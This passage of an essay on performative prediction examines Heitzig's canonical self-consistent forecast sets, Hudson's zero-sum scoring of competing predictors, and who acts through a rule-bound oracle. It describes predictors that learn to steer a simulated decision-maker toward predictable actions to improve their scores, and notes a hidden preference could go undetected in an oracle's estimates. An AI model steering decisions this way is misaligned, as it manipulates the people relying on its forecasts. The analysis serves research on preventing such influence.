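2. Announcing 0.4 would give 0.31, so the set becomes {0.31, 0.4}.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone would give 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together would give 0.27, so the set becomes {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.4}.

The set never loses a member, because a larger set has all the parts of the smaller one and some more. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a procedure with this property has a *least fixed point*, a strongly self-consistent set that lies inside all the others. Heitzig proposes that the oracle always report this set. If forecasts have no influence, it contains only the ordinary forecast. (There is a technical catch. The steps might approach 0.1 for ever without reaching it, so Heitzig allows only sets that include their own limits.)

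For the startup, the least answer contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.40. It therefore includes the forecast 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline is below the tipping point at 0.8, so the calculation moves toward the pessimistic forecast of 0.1 and never reaches the other two.

The gaps make this answer awkward to report. If the oracle may report only intervals, the answer becomes everything from 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves that such an answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly updating for the reaction, if higher forecasts never lower the chance of success and the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the single numbers in it. The oracle can find that forecast by computing 0.40, 0.31, 0.23 and so on, the same numbers that the retrained predictor announced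 to successive groups of founders.

Heitzig also offers an *even-handed* variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the startup, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

### Whether a canonical rule is neutral

The same founder's prospects differ greatly between these designs. The chances for sets come from Heitzig's formula. In the last row, the neutral point moves to 0.85 along with the baseline.

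| Design | Announcement | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Scaffold, with failure as the harm | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Scaffold, with a dangerous product as the harm | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Least answer | 0.10 to 0.26, and scattered points up to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Even-handed answer | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Least interval, if the baseline were 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.88 |

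Heitzig distinguishes three meanings of "unbiased". The least answer is *agency-neutral* because the oracle has nothing to select. It is *value-symmetric* because a question about failure produces the mirror-image set and leaves the founder's prospects unchanged. But it isn't *even-handed*, since it can leave out some self-consistent forecasts.

The first two claims are correct, but a rule can be agency-neutral without being neutral between outcomes. Somebody has to choose between the least answer and the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves open which better fits "canonical". In the startup example, that choice nearly doubles the founder's chance of success.

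The baseline matters even more. Heitzig defends leaving out the optimistic forecasts by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them, which is a good reason to call the least answer realistic. But the baseline depends on what investors do when the oracle gives no answer, and they may react differently to a blank page than to a notice that the oracle has declined to comment. Whoever designs that page could push a founder whose baseline is close to 0.8 into the other basin.

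The type of set can matter too. Under Heitzig's formula, the fractured answer and the interval from 0.10 to 0.40 have the same effect, because people respond only to the two ends. Investors who also considered how the probabilities were spread between the ends might react differently to the two answers. Heitzig writes that the rule has no parameters "beyond the choice of lattice" (the family of sets the oracle may report), and that choice could therefore be important.

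A less visible problem is that the rule depends on estimates that ordinary results never test. The oracle has to estimate what would follow an announcement of 0.4 alone or 0.31 alone, but it publishes only the final set. Heitzig lists this as an open question. With a baseline of 0.4, only a huge error could move the result to 0.9. With a baseline of 0.79, an error of little more than one percentage point could do it. Training that rewards only accuracy gives the oracle no reason to make such an error on purpose, but then the safety of the rule depends on the training, as it does for Bengio and colleagues. A hidden preference could remain undetected in these estimates.

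Heitzig's claim that choosing among self-consistent forecasts "is an act" also needs qualifying. It applies to a scaffold that has found three such forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and must publish one, but not to the retrained predictor, which never has a second candidate. But a system can act without having a choice, just as a clerk with no discretion still approves applications when she follows a fixed rule.

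### Making influence worthless

Hudson leaves predictors free to choose their forecasts and changes what they can gain by it. Two predictors forecast the same event, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If they announce p₁ and p₂ and the true chance is q, the difference between their expected quadratic losses is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)².

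The uncertainty of the event affects both equally and cancels out, so neither predictor gains by making the event more certain.

Hudson uses this for *conditional* forecasts, which state what would happen after each action a decision-maker might take. In the intensive care unit, where extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%, a single score-maximising predictor would report 90% without the care and a higher risk with it. The doctors would then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it reported honestly and they gave the care. If there are two predictors, the second can report the true 20%, so the doctors give the care and the truthful predictor scores better than the other.

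Hudson proves that with two or more predictors and a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to go to, a forecast can still influence what they order.

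In Hudson's experiments, a simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes, in situations described by eight variables. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors on the full gradient of their score, including the part that came from influencing the decision. Some predictors trained in the ordinary way, while others competed against an exact copy of themselves or against a slightly different forecast that the same network produced with some of its units randomly switched off.

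The ordinary predictors became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off early. With either kind of competition, both measures kept rising.

A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy reduced the steering about as well as a stop-gradient that removed influence from the training signal, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Competing against a slightly different forecast reduced it faster and further than the stop-gradient did. The experiments are good evidence that the scoring works when influence is easy to learn, but they are small and artificial, and Hudson says more realistic ones are still needed.

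Removing the reward for influence doesn't by itself stop predictors from settling systematically on one fixed point. Suppose two predictors gave the founder's investors ordinary public forecasts, and the investors reacted to the average, m. The difference between the predictors' losses would be 2(p₁ − p₂)(m − g(m)), so the lower forecast would win wherever the reaction curve is below the diagonal. If both announced 0.9, one could win by switching to 0.1, because the average would fall to 0.5 and the true chance to about 0.42, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. If both announced 0.1, neither could gain by changing. The pair would settle at 0.1, so the founder would probably fail, even though neither predictor has any stake in her failure.

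Conditional forecasts avoid this. The predictors would tell investors the startup's chance of success with and without their funding, and each forecast would have one correct answer. The investors would then decide what happens to the founder, which is a more familiar arrangement.

### Who acts through the rule

The oracle that reports Heitzig's least answer is the purest example of a rule-bound predictor. On Davidson's account, the founder's probable failure is something the oracle did if announcing the set was intentional under some description. The best candidate for that description is "reporting the least strongly self-consistent set". The oracle's output depends on its estimates in the way this goal would require, so the case for calling the announcement intentional is somewhat better than it is for the retrained predictor, which only prints a stored number. But the oracle never compares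 its answer with an alternative, so by McGinn's standard it doesn't select anything.

The simple dispositional theory implies that the oracle wants founders like this one to fail, because its answers reliably keep them in the pessimistic basin. The more demanding tests give the opposite result. If the baseline rose from 0.4 to 0.85, the oracle would report the optimistic interval, whereas a predictor that wanted failure would look for a way back to 0.1. If the oracle could press a button to offer the startup a grant, it would have no reason to press it or to avoid pressing it, because the rule covers only what to report. On the belief-mediated theory, the oracle wants at most to give the answer the rule requires.

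The people who adopted the rule have clearly acted, and they may want things that the oracle doesn't. One designer might choose the least answer because it commits the oracle to as little as possible, while foreseeing that it will discourage many founders. Like Strategic Bomber, that designer foresees harm without aiming at it. Another might choose the same rule because they have invested in the startups' competitors. The founder would hear the same set from both oracles, and no test on either oracle would show her which designer had chosen its rule.

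We can still distinguish the designers by how they would respond to a change of circumstances, as with the thermostat's designers in *Discovering Agents*. If baselines rose above 0.8 and the least answer began to help startups thrive, the first designer would have no reason to change the rule, but the second would start looking for another one.
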